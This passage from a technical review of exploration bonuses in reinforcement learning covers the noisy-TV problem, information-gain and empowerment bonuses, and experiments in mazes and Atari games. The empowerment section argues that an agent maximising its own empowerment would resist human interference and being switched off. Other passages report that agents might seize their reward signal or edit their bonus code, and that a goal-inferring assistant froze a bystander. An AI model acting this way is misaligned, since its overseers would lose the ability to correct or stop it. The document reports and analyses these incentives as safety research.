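They tested this on a row of eight states, with a task reward of 1 at the far end and episodes of eight steps. Near the start, a "watch TV" action moved the agent at random between two neighbouring states. The ordinary bonus was η/2 times the size of the prediction error, where η is a weight. No model could predict the result of watching TV correctly more than half the time, so with η = 4 the bonus for watching averaged 1 per step. This matched the task reward, and the TV was much closer to the start. With η at 4 or above, the agent reliably learned to watch TV. When the two scores replaced the ordinary bonus, the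 agent found the task reward sooner than it did without any bonus and kept collecting it. Each score also worked by itself.

The unfamiliarity score was 0 at the start, 1 in the next three states and 3 in the last four. With γ = 0.95, a step from the fourth state to the fifth gave a bonus of 0.95 × 3 − 1 = 1.85, and the step back gave 0.95 × 1 − 3 = −2.05. The researchers set the scores by hand, and these happened to favour steps towards the reward, but a real program would have to learn them.

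Once the agent has moved on, an old model and an old set of examples no longer guide it anywhere new, so Lidayan and colleagues suggest refreshing both from time to time. The model must stay fixed within each episode, and the examples must stay fixed until the accuracy score has almost stopped rising. If the designer refreshes the examples too often, the guarantee may never take effect, but if too rarely, the agent may run out of reasons to explore.

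### How long the guarantees can take

None of these proofs shows that an agent will learn quickly. Strehl and Littman's limit on the number of poor steps is proportional to S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶), where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. For 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that comes to 200 billion steps, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. This is a worst-case limit, so an agent may learn much faster, but a designer can't use it to decide how long to train. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) argues that such guarantees apply only after a long period of learning, while practical uses need satisfactory behaviour soon. It proposes weaker guarantees that allow this.

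The proofs for cancelling payments also assume that the agent looks far enough ahead to see them cancel. Lidayan and colleagues calculated how much an agent can lose if it maximises the combined reward over only the next k steps. The loss is at most

2γ^k(Φ_max + R_max γ/(1 − γ))

where Φ_max is the largest possible score and R_max the largest task reward. If both are 1 and γ = 0.95, the limit is 0.24 for an agent that looks 100 steps ahead. For one that looks 10 steps ahead it is 24, which is more than the 20 that any policy could earn if rewards are never negative. The formula then guarantees nothing. The agents that most need a bonus are often short-sighted, so the guarantee is weakest where a bonus is most useful.

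Long episodes make the problem worse. Forbes and colleagues' 2025 paper used *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent hardly ever finds task reward without a bonus, to test several methods that leave the best policy unchanged. These included cancelling the bonus at the end of the episode, cancelling it after a fixed delay, and steadily lowering its weight to zero before training ended. None did better than ordinary RND, which doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

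The new method changes a bonus only where the bonus would otherwise change the agent's choice. Suppose the best action for the task is worth 10 in task reward and another action is worth 9, but the other action also leads to bonuses worth 3. The agent would choose the other action, because its total is 12. The method lowers that action's bonus by slightly more than 2, so that its total stays just below 10. If the bonuses had been worth only 0.5, the method would not have changed them. It also raises the bonus for the best action if needed to keep that action's total highest. Unlike cancelling, the method allows the total bonus to differ between actions, and it doesn't require episodes. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it did better than both ordinary RND and the earlier safe methods.

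The guarantee assumes that the true value of every action is known. In practice, the agent's networks estimate these values. The estimates are least reliable early in training, before the agent has found much task reward, which is when it depends most on the bonus.

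## Exact analysis of what a perfect maximiser would do

To study a bonus separately from the agent's mistakes, researchers work out what an agent would do if it maximised the bonus perfectly. As agents improve, they estimate values better and plan further ahead, which removes some of the problems with bonuses but also makes the agents better at collecting them. If the bonus doesn't match what the designer wants, a capable agent may exploit a difference that a weaker one would never have found.

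### Comparing policies by what their records can reproduce

Viteri and colleagues began by defining what it means for one policy to explore better than another. They assume a set of possible *worlds*, each a complete rule for how the environment responds to actions. The agent doesn't know which world it is in, and it records its actions and observations as it goes. The test is whether that record can substitute for the one another policy would have collected.

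Suppose one agent opens an envelope and reads a number, while another tosses a coin that everyone knows is fair. Anyone with the first agent's record can produce a record like the second agent's by tossing another coin, but nobody can work out the number from the second agent's record, because the toss doesn't depend on the number. Opening the envelope therefore *strictly dominates* tossing the coin.

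The conversion from one record to another can involve random choices, but it must give every possible record the right probability in every world, without information about which world is real. Its error is the largest gap, across all worlds, between the probabilities it produces and the correct ones. If the missing fact is the answer to a yes-or-no question, guessing gives an error of 1/2. The agent can collect data for any length of time before the comparison, but the other policy always starts from the beginning. An agent that closes off an option early is therefore still judged on what that option would have revealed.

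### The alarm machine

The main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent chooses between two permanent modes:

- In inspection mode, the first reading reveals whether the alarm will ever ring. After that the display stays off.
- In play mode, the first reading is random and the display stays on. It shows a digit, which the agent controls with two buttons, and a colour, which the machine picks at random.

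Display readings alternate with alarm readings, and the agent observes the alarm in both modes.

The agent can't learn anything from the display because it already knows how the display works. An agent that inspected could write a realistic record of play by making up the display readings and copying the alarm readings. An agent that played can't write a record of inspection, because however long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later. If the agent inspects with probability s, its error in reproducing the inspection is (1 − s)/2, and further observation doesn't reduce this error.

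### What each bonus favours at startup

For the count-based bonus, Viteri and colleagues used pseudo-counts of the machine's four possible readings. An agent that inspects sees the same blank reading almost every time, so over 64 steps it can't collect more than 16.4. An agent that plays and keeps pressing the same button collects about 24 on average. They proved that for any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the total bonus skips the inspection. (They chose 64 to make the proof simple, and the true threshold may be lower.)

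The average bonus per step goes to zero in both modes, as it should, but the gap between the total bonuses keeps growing. By 10,000 steps, the totals are about 340 and 200. The agent makes its permanent choice at the first step, when all the bonuses are still to come, so the later fading doesn't change that choice.

A reward for surprise has the same effect. The table shows how many bits of surprise an agent can expect from each reading if it believes the alarm has a 1/2 chance of never ringing, a 1/4 chance of ringing at the first alarm reading, a 1/8 chance at the second, and so on.

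| Reading | After choosing inspection | After choosing play |
|---|---|---|
| Startup | 2 | 2 |
| Each display reading | 0 | 1 |
| First alarm reading | 0.5 | 0.81 |

The startup reading is equally unpredictable in both modes, so the bonus gives the agent no credit for learning the answer. Every later reading is at least as surprising in play mode, so the bonus there is never smaller, and no discount can reverse the agent's preference for play mode.

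An empowerment bonus also makes the agent prefer play at every discount, since the agent can control the digit only while the display is on. With empowerment measured one step ahead, the active display adds γ/(1 − γ²) bits to the agent's discounted total. This amount is larger for agents that give more weight to the future, rising from 4.7 bits at γ = 0.9 to 49.7 at γ = 0.99. With a bonus weight of 1, the agent would inspect only if doing so brought in at least that much extra task reward.

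An agent that maximises information gain inspects if it discounts future gains at all, because inspecting gives it one bit immediately. If it played instead, it would get the same information slowly, by listening to the alarm. Over unlimited time it gains two bits in either mode, so an agent that didn't discount would have no preference.

That tie also shows how strict the test is. After ten silent alarm readings, an agent that skipped the inspection puts the chance that the alarm will still ring at about one in a thousand. Its ignorance, averaged over the possible worlds, shrinks towards zero, so skipping the inspection only delays what it learns. It fails the test only because the test also includes worlds in which the alarm rings after ten billion steps. A designer who doesn't care about such worlds might consider the agent's record good enough.

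Other examples in the paper don't depend on this. In one, an agent can either read an unknown bit or move at random to one of two dead ends, and can't go back afterwards. The bonus, the maximum occupancy principle, rewards variety in the agent's actions and their results. The best policy for this bonus makes all three endings equally likely, so the agent reads the bit only a third of the time. In a similar example, an agent rewarded for visiting a variety of states goes to a random state and never learns the bit. In both examples, the loss is permanent, even averaged over worlds.

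### Three bits in stages or four at once

Information gain is one way to measure how far an agent's beliefs have moved, but others look just as reasonable. Viteri and colleagues compared four measures in an environment with an unknown four-bit string, where all 16 strings are equally likely. The agent can either see all four bits at once or see three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth.

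| Reward for each change in beliefs | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Squared changes in probability (Brier) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute changes in probability | 1.88 | 3 |
| Squared changes in the square roots of probabilities (Hellinger) | 1.5 | 1.76 |

The absolute measure is the easiest to follow. When the agent sees all four bits at once, the probability of the true string rises from 1/16 to 1 and the probabilities of the others fall by the same total amount, so the changes add up to 15/8, or about 1.88. When it sees a single bit, the probabilities of half the remaining strings drop to zero and the rest double, so the changes add up to 1. The agent can never earn more than 2 from a single update, however much it learns, but it earns 3 from three one-bit updates. Information gain and the Brier measure don't have this flaw, because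 their expected totals depend only on what the agent knows at the end.

A perfect maximiser of either the absolute or the Hellinger measure prefers the three bits for any γ of 0.9 or more. With both measures, it chose inspection in the alarm example, so a measure's success in one environment is weak evidence that it will succeed in another.

The result for learning progress is more limited, and concerns an ideal version that rewards improvements in compressing the agent's record. The example is a machine with two buttons. One reveals an unknown bit and the other gives the result of a coin toss, and the machine then repeats that first result forever. A compressor without information about which button is which gives the same scores to both, because a meaningful bit and a random one are equally easy to compress. For any such compressor, there is a way to wire the buttons so that some policy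 with the highest possible score never learns the unknown bit. Other policies may score equally well and learn it, and building information about the wiring into the compressor could remove the problem.

### When information gain succeeds

Viteri and colleagues proved two results about total information gain, summed without discounting. They assumed that there are finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations, and that the agent starts by giving every world a nonzero probability. Under these conditions, any policy that strictly dominates another has a higher total information gain. If there is a policy whose records can reproduce those of every other policy, the policies that maximise the total are exactly those with this property. The same holds for the Brier measure.

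The proof relies on a small average error implying a small error in every world. With 1,000 equally likely worlds, an average error of 0.0001 means the error in any one world is at most 0.1. This step fails for the alarm machine, which has infinitely many worlds, with probabilities that get as close to zero as we like.

Discounting can also break the guarantee. At γ = 0.9, an agent that must choose between learning one bit now and two bits in ten steps takes the one bit, because the two later bits have a discounted value of only about 0.7 bits. Sometimes no policy can learn everything. If a machine reveals one of two unknown bits and then goes blank, the agent cannot learn the other, whatever its reward.

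They also built a score directly from the errors in reproducing other policies' records. It never prefers a dominated policy, even with infinitely many worlds, but no algorithm can compute it in general. They tested a simplified version on 22 small sets of worlds, planning three steps ahead and then measuring how well the records reproduced four-step ones. It did better than the Brier measure in 18 cases and worse in two. In an earlier benchmark it never beat the Brier measure, so there is little reason yet to prefer it in practice.

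These results assume that the agent plans exactly, with a known set of possible worlds, and receives no task reward. An agent that needed to know about the alarm for its task might inspect it despite the display. Real agents also have to learn their policies, and they may try the inspection during training even if their final policy skips it. The researchers built the examples to separate the bonus from the information, so the proofs show that a perfect maximiser can go wrong, but not how often it would in ordinary environments. The test also doesn't measure whether the information is useful, since an agent that maximises information gain will inspect the alarm even if nobody cares whether it rings.

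### Agents that seek only knowledge

Theorists had already studied perfect agents whose only goal was to learn. An early design by Laurent Orseau rewarded the agent for observations it considered improbable. This works in deterministic environments, where an observation can surprise the agent only if it gives the agent new information. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that seeking surprise and seeking information are the same goal in such environments. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that in deterministic computable environments, surprise-seeking and information-seeking agents both eventually do as well as possible at their goal.

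Agents that seek surprise and agents that seek information behave differently in a random environment. Orseau said in Muehlhauser's 2013 interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* that the early agent might watch a detuned television forever. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, put a source of random signals next to the starting point of a grid. The agents that sought surprise stayed beside it and stopped exploring, while the one that sought information ignored it.

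Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) introduced the information-seeking design in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*. They proved that their agent doesn't treat noise as information and that it learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. It also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, where it could predict its future perfectly but would have nothing left to learn.

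The result about untaken actions covers only what the agent can still do from its current position, so it is consistent with the four-bit example. An agent that has seen three bits in stages can predict everything that might happen to it from then on, but it still doesn't know the fourth bit, which it could have learned only by choosing differently at the start.

Orseau gave another argument for rewarding knowledge. An agent that maximises ordinary reward may take control of its reward signal and set it as high as possible. Knowledge is harder to fake, because an agent that plants information in its environment already knows what it planted. This argument covers tampering with the environment, but a real agent might also be able to change the program that calculates its bonus. In the same interview, Orseau warned that an artificial agent's code and memory are part of the world and can be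 modified.

### Exploring until something goes wrong

A designer might want an agent that never completely stops exploring, so that it is guaranteed to eventually find a better policy if one exists. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that this guarantee is dangerous in environments where some mistakes are irreversible.

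The analysis covers agents that are *asymptotically optimal* in every environment a computer could simulate. The stronger form of this property requires that the agent's policy eventually become as good as any policy could be from the agent's current position. This standard is modest, because an agent that has fallen into a trap meets it by doing as well as any agent could there.

Their proof has two steps:

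1. Suppose the agent has tried some course of action a thousand times with poor results and never tries it again. There is a possible environment that would have looked exactly the same so far, but in which the next attempt would bring the highest possible reward forever. To be optimal in that environment too, the agent has to try again. The same reasoning applies after any number of attempts, so the agent must try everything infinitely often.
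2. If some course of action has at least a fixed chance of destroying the agent, repeating it without end eventually will. At a risk of 1% per attempt, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500.

The agent avoids destruction only if it loses the ability to cause it, which Cohen and colleagues call being "incapacitated". The theorem assumes that the real environment offers no way to get almost the highest possible reward forever, because an agent that found one could safely stop exploring.

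Making exploration rarer over time doesn't avoid this outcome. The theorem covers Inq, an agent from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) that explores more when it expects to learn more. Its chance of exploring approaches zero, but it never stops exploring. An agent that explored with probability 1/t at step t would do so only about 14 times in its first million steps, but the number would still grow without limit. A bonus that fades without reaching zero could have the same effect if it kept sending the agent back to dangerous actions.

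The theorem is less alarming in some respects than the paper's title. It gives no date for the disaster, and by its definition a chess program that has no way to destroy itself is incapacitated from the start. It applies only to agents with a guarantee covering every computable environment, which no practical system has. But it shows that a designer can't have both that guarantee and lasting safety in a world with real traps.

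Orseau and colleagues' result is about traps that an agent can foresee. An agent unsure whether an unfamiliar action leads to a trap may learn a lot by trying it, so a reward for information doesn't protect the agent from traps it can't yet recognise.

The theorem does not apply to a Bayes-optimal agent, because such an agent may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action either starts giving a reward of 1 at some unknown step and continues from then on, or never gives any reward. The agent assigns probability 1/4 to the second action giving reward from the start and 1/2 to its never doing so, and it discounts at 0.9. Trying the second action at the first step raises the agent's expected reward from 0.5 to 0.5875 per step, as a discounted average. But if it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that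 the action will ever give reward falls to 1 in 103. Trying again would then give an expected average of at most 0.455, so the agent takes the safe action from then on.

The agent may be wrong to stop, and it will never find out. One author recalls wondering as a child whether a jump from high enough would let him fly. He thought it unlikely and didn't test it, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful.

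Their alternative is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a trusted mentor, such as a human. The more information Mentee expects to gain, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next actions. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. In a simple environment with traps and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. Its guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, since Mentee may never find a strategy much better than the mentor's. It is also only as safe as the mentor.

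### Empowerment as a reason to gain control

Unlike information gain, an empowerment bonus doesn't fade as the agent learns, so the agent always has a reason to keep its influence or gain more. A capable agent could seek the advantages Klyubin and colleagues gave as examples, such as money and social status.

An agent that perfectly maximises empowerment would also have a reason to resist interference. Suppose it can reliably bring about any of eight outcomes, which gives it 3 bits of empowerment. If a person steps in unpredictably half the time and picks one of the eight at random, the agent's empowerment falls to 0.78 bits. If the person switches it off, its actions no longer affect anything and its empowerment is zero. The agent therefore does better by preventing both, even if its designer wanted the bonus only to help it learn.

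An agent with no bonus may seek control too, because control is useful for many tasks. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Turner and colleagues as suggesting that most reward functions favour keeping future choices open. But an agent with only a task reward has no use for control that doesn't help with the task, whereas an empowerment bonus rewards that control too.

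*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, distinguishes empowerment from *power*, which is the ability to earn reward under many possible goals. Being able to choose a lamp's colour increases empowerment, but increases power only if some of those goals depend on the colour.

An empowerment bonus becomes riskier as the agent improves, because a weak agent can do little to avoid being switched off, but a strong one might succeed. So far this argument rests on the definition of empowerment. The exact analysis of the alarm supports only part of it, by showing that a perfect maximiser gives up useful information to keep control of something useless.

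One reply is to use a short horizon, measuring empowerment over only a few steps, so that money counts for little unless the agent can spend it almost immediately. But the agent can still plan far ahead to reach a place where its short-term influence is high. It may cross a building to stand beside the lamp. In the alarm example, it skips the inspection however many steps the program uses to measure empowerment.

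The designer can also make the agent short-sighted by lowering γ. At γ = 0.1, the active display is worth 0.1 bits, compared with 49.7 at γ = 0.99. But a task reward ten steps away then counts for one ten-billionth of its value, so the agent is of little use for tasks that take many steps.

### Rewarding human empowerment instead

Another reply is to reward the agent for a person's empowerment instead of its own. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) cites a 2017 paper by Salge and Polani as an example. This is attractive because an assistant doesn't need to know what the person wants, since having more options helps with most goals. But empowerment then becomes the task itself instead of a temporary aid to exploration, so any flaw in how it is measured is permanent.

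*AvE* (2020) gives the example of a robot that opens doors because this lets a person reach more places. It describes itself as the first method to use empowerment successfully to assist real people. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies empowerment to language models that help people write text such as computer code. The assistant learns to write only what another language model can easily predict, such as routine code, and to stop where the person has a real choice to make, such as a design decision.

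A short horizon can make such an assistant harmful. In a gridworld test by Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022), an assistant that looked far enough ahead moved aside to let another agent through a tunnel to a reward. With a shorter horizon, it blocked the way, because the tunnel offered few choices and the assistant couldn't foresee what lay beyond it.

Helping one person may also affect others. Yang and colleagues tested this on 5 by 5 grids with an assistant, a user and a bystander. The user and the bystander each moved towards goals that kept reappearing in new places, and boxes could block their way. They trained one kind of assistant to increase the user's empowerment over the next three steps, and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

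| What the assistant could do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Most of these figures are hard to interpret because the paper's definition counts any decrease, however small, so an assistant with no consistent effect on the bystander should reach about 50%. Against that baseline, the assistants trained on empowerment did little harm overall, and the two most capable ones harmed the bystander less often than chance. The clear case of harm is the assistant that pursued the user's inferred goal and could freeze the bystander, at 96%. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The assistant trained on empowerment already expected the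 bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

Individual layouts show more clearly how an assistant trained on empowerment can do harm. In one, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because doing so wouldn't have helped the user.

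The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 of the 110 layouts they used, the ordinary version had reduced the bystander's empowerment. The new reward increased it in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Someone still has to decide how much each person's empowerment should count, and the calculation gets harder with every person added.

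*HumanAgencyBench* and *Who's in Charge?* (2026) look more broadly at how assistants affect people's control over their own lives. In one *HumanAgencyBench* test, a simulated student asks for guidance without the answer, and the assistant scores well if it helps without giving it. *Who's in Charge?* studied real conversations with AI assistants and found a meaningful potential for disempowerment. It warns that developers who optimise for short-term user satisfaction may be training assistants to undermine users' long-term empowerment.

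Human empowerment also has the lamp problem. An assistant could raise a person's score by filling the room with coloured lamps and switches, because the measure counts the outcomes a person can bring about, whether or not the person wants them. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proposes a measure that accounts for what people know and what they expect others to do. To use it, the AI needs a general understanding of how its environment works and a model of how people with particular goals behave. If the model of people is wrong, the AI may give them options they can't or won't use.

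## Experiments with endless randomness, on machines and on people

The alarm machine shows what a perfect maximiser would do, but real agents learn by trial and error and might never notice a distraction, or might get past it. Researchers test this by putting a source of endless randomness into a maze or game and comparing how agents behave with and without it. These tests are based on the noisy-TV problem, a thought experiment in which a curious agent stays in front of a television because it can never learn to predict what comes next.

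### A television in a maze

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested the thought experiment directly. They built a 3D maze with nine rooms and started the agent in the room furthest from the goal. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. The task reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The agent never found the goal with task reward alone, but with a prediction-error bonus added, it usually learned to reach the goal every time.

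They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, but in some long runs the agent still learned to reach the goal consistently.

Suppose the television has eight equally likely channels and the bonus is surprise measured in bits. The best possible model gives each channel a probability of 1/8, so every switch earns the agent 3 bits, however often it has switched before. A new room may give a larger bonus at first, but that bonus shrinks as the model learns the room. As Burda and colleagues point out, even with a perfect model the average bonus equals the entropy of the outcome, so the agent seeks out whatever is most random.

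One version of their agent used the features of Pathak and colleagues, which omit things such as leaves in a breeze because these give no clue to what the agent did. But if a television's picture changes only when the agent presses a button on the remote control, the change is the best evidence that it pressed the button, so representing the picture helps the encoder identify the action. These features can therefore filter out noise that the agent only sees but fail to filter out noise that it triggers.

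### Noise the agent sees and noise it triggers

Burda and colleagues tested only triggered noise, but Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) tested both kinds in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*. In each episode, their agents had two minutes in a new maze and earned a reward of 10 every time they reached the goal. A television covered the lower right quarter of the agent's view. In one version it showed new static at every step, and in the others it changed only when the agent used a special action. The table gives average rewards over 30 runs.

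| Bonus | No television | Static at every step | Static on demand | One of 30 pictures on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 11.6 | 9.8 | 8.5 |
| Prediction error | 23.8 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Reachability, network trained beforehand | 26.2 | 18.7 | 14.8 | 13.1 |
| Reachability, network trained alongside | 41.6 | 28.2 | 18.9 | 18.5 |
| New positions on the map | 56.7 | 38.8 | 39.3 | 37.4 |

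An agent without a bonus has no reason to watch static, yet the television cut its reward by more than half. The agent in the last row still lost about a third, although its bonus was based on its true position, which the television can't affect. So much of the harm comes from the television hiding part of the view and, in the on-demand versions, adding a useless action. The prediction-error agent was 12% behind the agent with no bonus before the television was added, 34% behind with constant static, and 22% behind with static on demand. Attraction to the noise can explain at most the increase over the original 12%, and these figures give no evidence that static on demand attracts the agent more than constant static.

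The reachability bonus is Savinov and colleagues' own method. A network estimates whether the agent could get from one view to another within a few steps, and the agent earns a bonus for a view that is more than a few steps from everything in its memory. A new channel is only one step from the old one, so it should earn little. But the first version of the network needed 2.5 million steps of random action before the agent started learning, and the bonus is per-episode, so it doesn't fade over training. Static on demand still reduced the scores of the two versions by 44% and 55%.

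### Distractions that nobody planted

Putting a television in a maze helps researchers find out which bonuses can fail, because they can run the same maze without it. It is little help in estimating how often those bonuses fail elsewhere, because the researchers make the noise strong, let the agent reach it by pressing one button, and ensure that it is useless for the task. In an ordinary environment, randomness may be weak or hard to reach, and some of it matters. For example, a delivery robot can't predict the weather exactly but shouldn't ignore it.

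Burda and colleagues built their television because they hadn't seen the problem in any of their games. Other researchers have found it without adding a source of randomness themselves.

The standard actions in Savinov and colleagues' mazes include firing a weapon, and the prediction-error agent learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition. In a version without task reward, it scored 72 on a measure of the area covered, while an agent with no bonus scored 191. Removing the weapon barely helped. The prediction-error agent then scored 87, and the agent with no bonus scored 217. The prediction-error agent now tended to get stuck near walls with varied textures, and Savinov and colleagues suspect this was because small movements change the view most there.

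In *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2022), Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues describe another case, which they noticed in videos from Pathak and colleagues' work. In the Atari game *Bank Heist*, the player drives through a maze robbing banks, and the banks move to random places whenever the car leaves the maze. An agent trained only on prediction error explored at first, then settled into driving in and out of the maze and dropping dynamite, which exploded at times it couldn't predict.

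In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the randomness came from *sticky actions*, a standard rule that makes the game sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of the one it just chose. The rule stops agents from succeeding by memorising a sequence of moves. Burda and colleagues compared RND with an otherwise identical agent whose bonus was the error in predicting the next observation. That agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. At the boundary, a repeated action can change which room appears next, so the agent cannot reliably predict the next screen and its prediction error stays large. It scored 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no bonus and 8,152 for RND.

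These cases show that traps occur in environments that nobody designed as traps. Researchers report a trap when they notice one, so the cases aren't a random sample and can't show how common the problem is.

### Dancing with skulls

RND has a failing that doesn't depend on randomness. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had collected all the task reward it could reliably get, it often started interacting with dangerous objects. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They called this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in *Pitfall!*.

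Their tentative explanation is that dangerous situations are hard to get into, so the agent's past experience gives the predictor few examples to learn from, and the bonus stays high. The agent can stay in a safe corridor long enough for it to become familiar, but it may die a moment after jumping over a skull. Dying also lost the agent little in these runs, because it counted bonuses beyond "game over" and by this stage expected little more task reward.

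The bonus would presumably fade here too, after enough jumps. That is acceptable in a game, but a robot with the same bonus would have a reason to seek out near-accidents until they became familiar. The behaviour also appears just when the agent has run out of task reward that it knows how to get. Switching off the bonus at that point could be a mistake, because the agent may just not have found the next reward yet and still need to explore.

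### Subtracting the predictable amount of noise

No agent can predict which channel will come up next, but it can learn how wrong its predictions usually are. Mavor-Parker and colleagues used this to correct the prediction-error bonus. Their network makes two predictions about the next observation: its average, μ, and its variance, v, which measures how widely the outcomes spread around that average. The bonus is

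bonus = (s′ − μ)² − c × v

where s′ is what the agent actually observes and c is a weight. (For an image, the program adds up the squared errors and the variances of all the pixels.)

To teach the network both predictions, they trained it to minimise

(s′ − μ)²/v + w × log v

A larger v reduces the first term but increases the second, so predicting a lot of noise helps only where the network's errors are large. The best value of v is the average squared error divided by w.

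Suppose a lamp shows 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best prediction is the average, 0.5, so the squared error is always 0.25. With w = 1 the network learns v = 0.25, and with c = 1 the bonus is zero. If the agent then enters a corridor where the squared error is also 0.25 but the network predicts a variance of only 0.05, it gets a bonus of 0.20.

The main weakness is that the network estimates noise only from the size of its errors, not their cause. If it keeps making errors on something it could eventually learn, it may count them as noise, and the bonus can disappear before the agent has learned anything. Mavor-Parker and colleagues warn that noise estimates are also less reliable in unfamiliar places, which is where an exploring agent needs them.

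The method was tested in a grid of rooms where a special action replaced about half of the agent's observation with random numbers. The results depended heavily on w. The table gives the number of new states the agent visited with c = 1.

| w | Share of the noise subtracted, in theory | New states without the noise | New states with the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Ten times the noise | 100 | 92 |
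| 1 | All of it | 85 | 5 |
| 10 | A tenth | 44 | 3 |

In theory w = 1 should be right, but with that value the agent was trapped. The observations in this grid contain little detail, so the network tended to predict too little noise. The researchers therefore used w = 0.1, which subtracts too much, and kept the bonus between 0 and 1 so that it couldn't become negative.

The *Super Mario Bros.* experiments used c = 2. Without a television, the agent got furthest with the weakest correction, w = 10, reaching a distance of 1,092, compared with 616 for w = 1. With a television, it reached 451 with w = 10 and 715 with w = 1. A designer who doesn't know how noisy the environment is can't tell which setting to choose.

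### Methods that were supposed to be immune

Mavor-Parker and colleagues also tested two bonuses that many researchers had thought were safe from noise. One was RND, whose target always produces the same output for the same picture. The other was *ensemble disagreement*, in which several models learn from the same data and the bonus is the variance of their predictions. On pure noise, all the models should eventually predict the same average, so the bonus should vanish.

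In the grid of rooms, random numbers on demand trapped the RND agent but not the agent with the ensemble. The researchers then added an action to *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders* that replaced the game screen with a random photograph. The new action trapped agents with either bonus and agents using ordinary prediction error, with or without Pathak and colleagues' features. Only the agent that subtracted the predicted noise kept exploring. When static replaced the photographs in *Super Mario Bros.*, the agent with the ensemble did even worse.

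The arguments for immunity apply after enough training. With thousands of photographs or an endless supply of static, the agent rarely sees the same picture twice, so neither bonus has time to fade. These agents also received no task reward, so they had no other incentive to leave the button. Without the television, RND and prediction error in Pathak and colleagues' features both did better than the corrected bonus, which worked on raw pixels, a poor basis for prediction in these games.

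### Judging an outcome in hindsight

In *Curiosity in Hindsight*, Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022) ask whether the agent can make sense of an outcome afterwards, which avoids having to estimate the amount of noise.

Their example is a bet on a hidden die. An agent bets on 6 and loses. It couldn't have predicted this, but if it knows the rules, it can work out that the die showed a number from 1 to 5. It fills in one of those numbers at random, say 4. Given the bet and a roll of 4, the loss is certain. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, even an agent that knows the rules has an average squared error of 5/36, or about 0.14, when it predicts the result in advance, but its error is zero when it uses the roll it filled in afterward. An agent that doesn't know the rules can't fill in the roll correctly, so it still makes errors, which give it a reason to keep betting until it learns.

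The method does this with three networks. A *generator* looks at the situation, the action and the outcome, and produces a list of numbers z that plays the part of the die roll. A *reconstructor* uses the situation, the action and z to work out the outcome. A *critic* estimates how much z reveals about the situation and the action. The bonus is

bonus = (error of the reconstruction)/λ + (how much z reveals about the situation and action)

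where λ is a weight.

Without the second term, the generator could copy the outcome into z. The reconstruction would then be perfect everywhere, and the agent would have no reason to explore. For example, if one door always leads to a kitchen and another to a bedroom, a z that records "kitchen" also reveals which door the agent chose, and the second term penalises that. It doesn't penalise recording the die roll, because over many bets the filled-in numbers are spread evenly from 1 to 6 whichever number the agent bets on.

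Jarrett and colleagues proved that, with a small enough λ, this bonus is at least as large as the gap between the agent's model and the real environment, and that it falls to zero once all three networks are as good as they can be. The proof assumes that the networks can represent the truth. In practice, the critic may also fail to detect some of what z reveals, and z could then carry information that the agent should have learned to predict.

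They added the method to BYOL-Explore and tested it in a small maze with four moving blocks, which the agent had to pass to make progress. The agent received no task reward.

| Noise in the maze | BYOL-Explore | RND | Hindsight version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Explored it all | Explored it all | Explored it all |
| Blocks move at random | Got little further than the second block | Explored it all | Explored it all |
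| Random pixels on a quarter of frames | Did much worse | Did worse | Explored it all, slightly later |
| Random pixels whenever the agent does nothing | Trapped at once | Did much worse | Explored it all |

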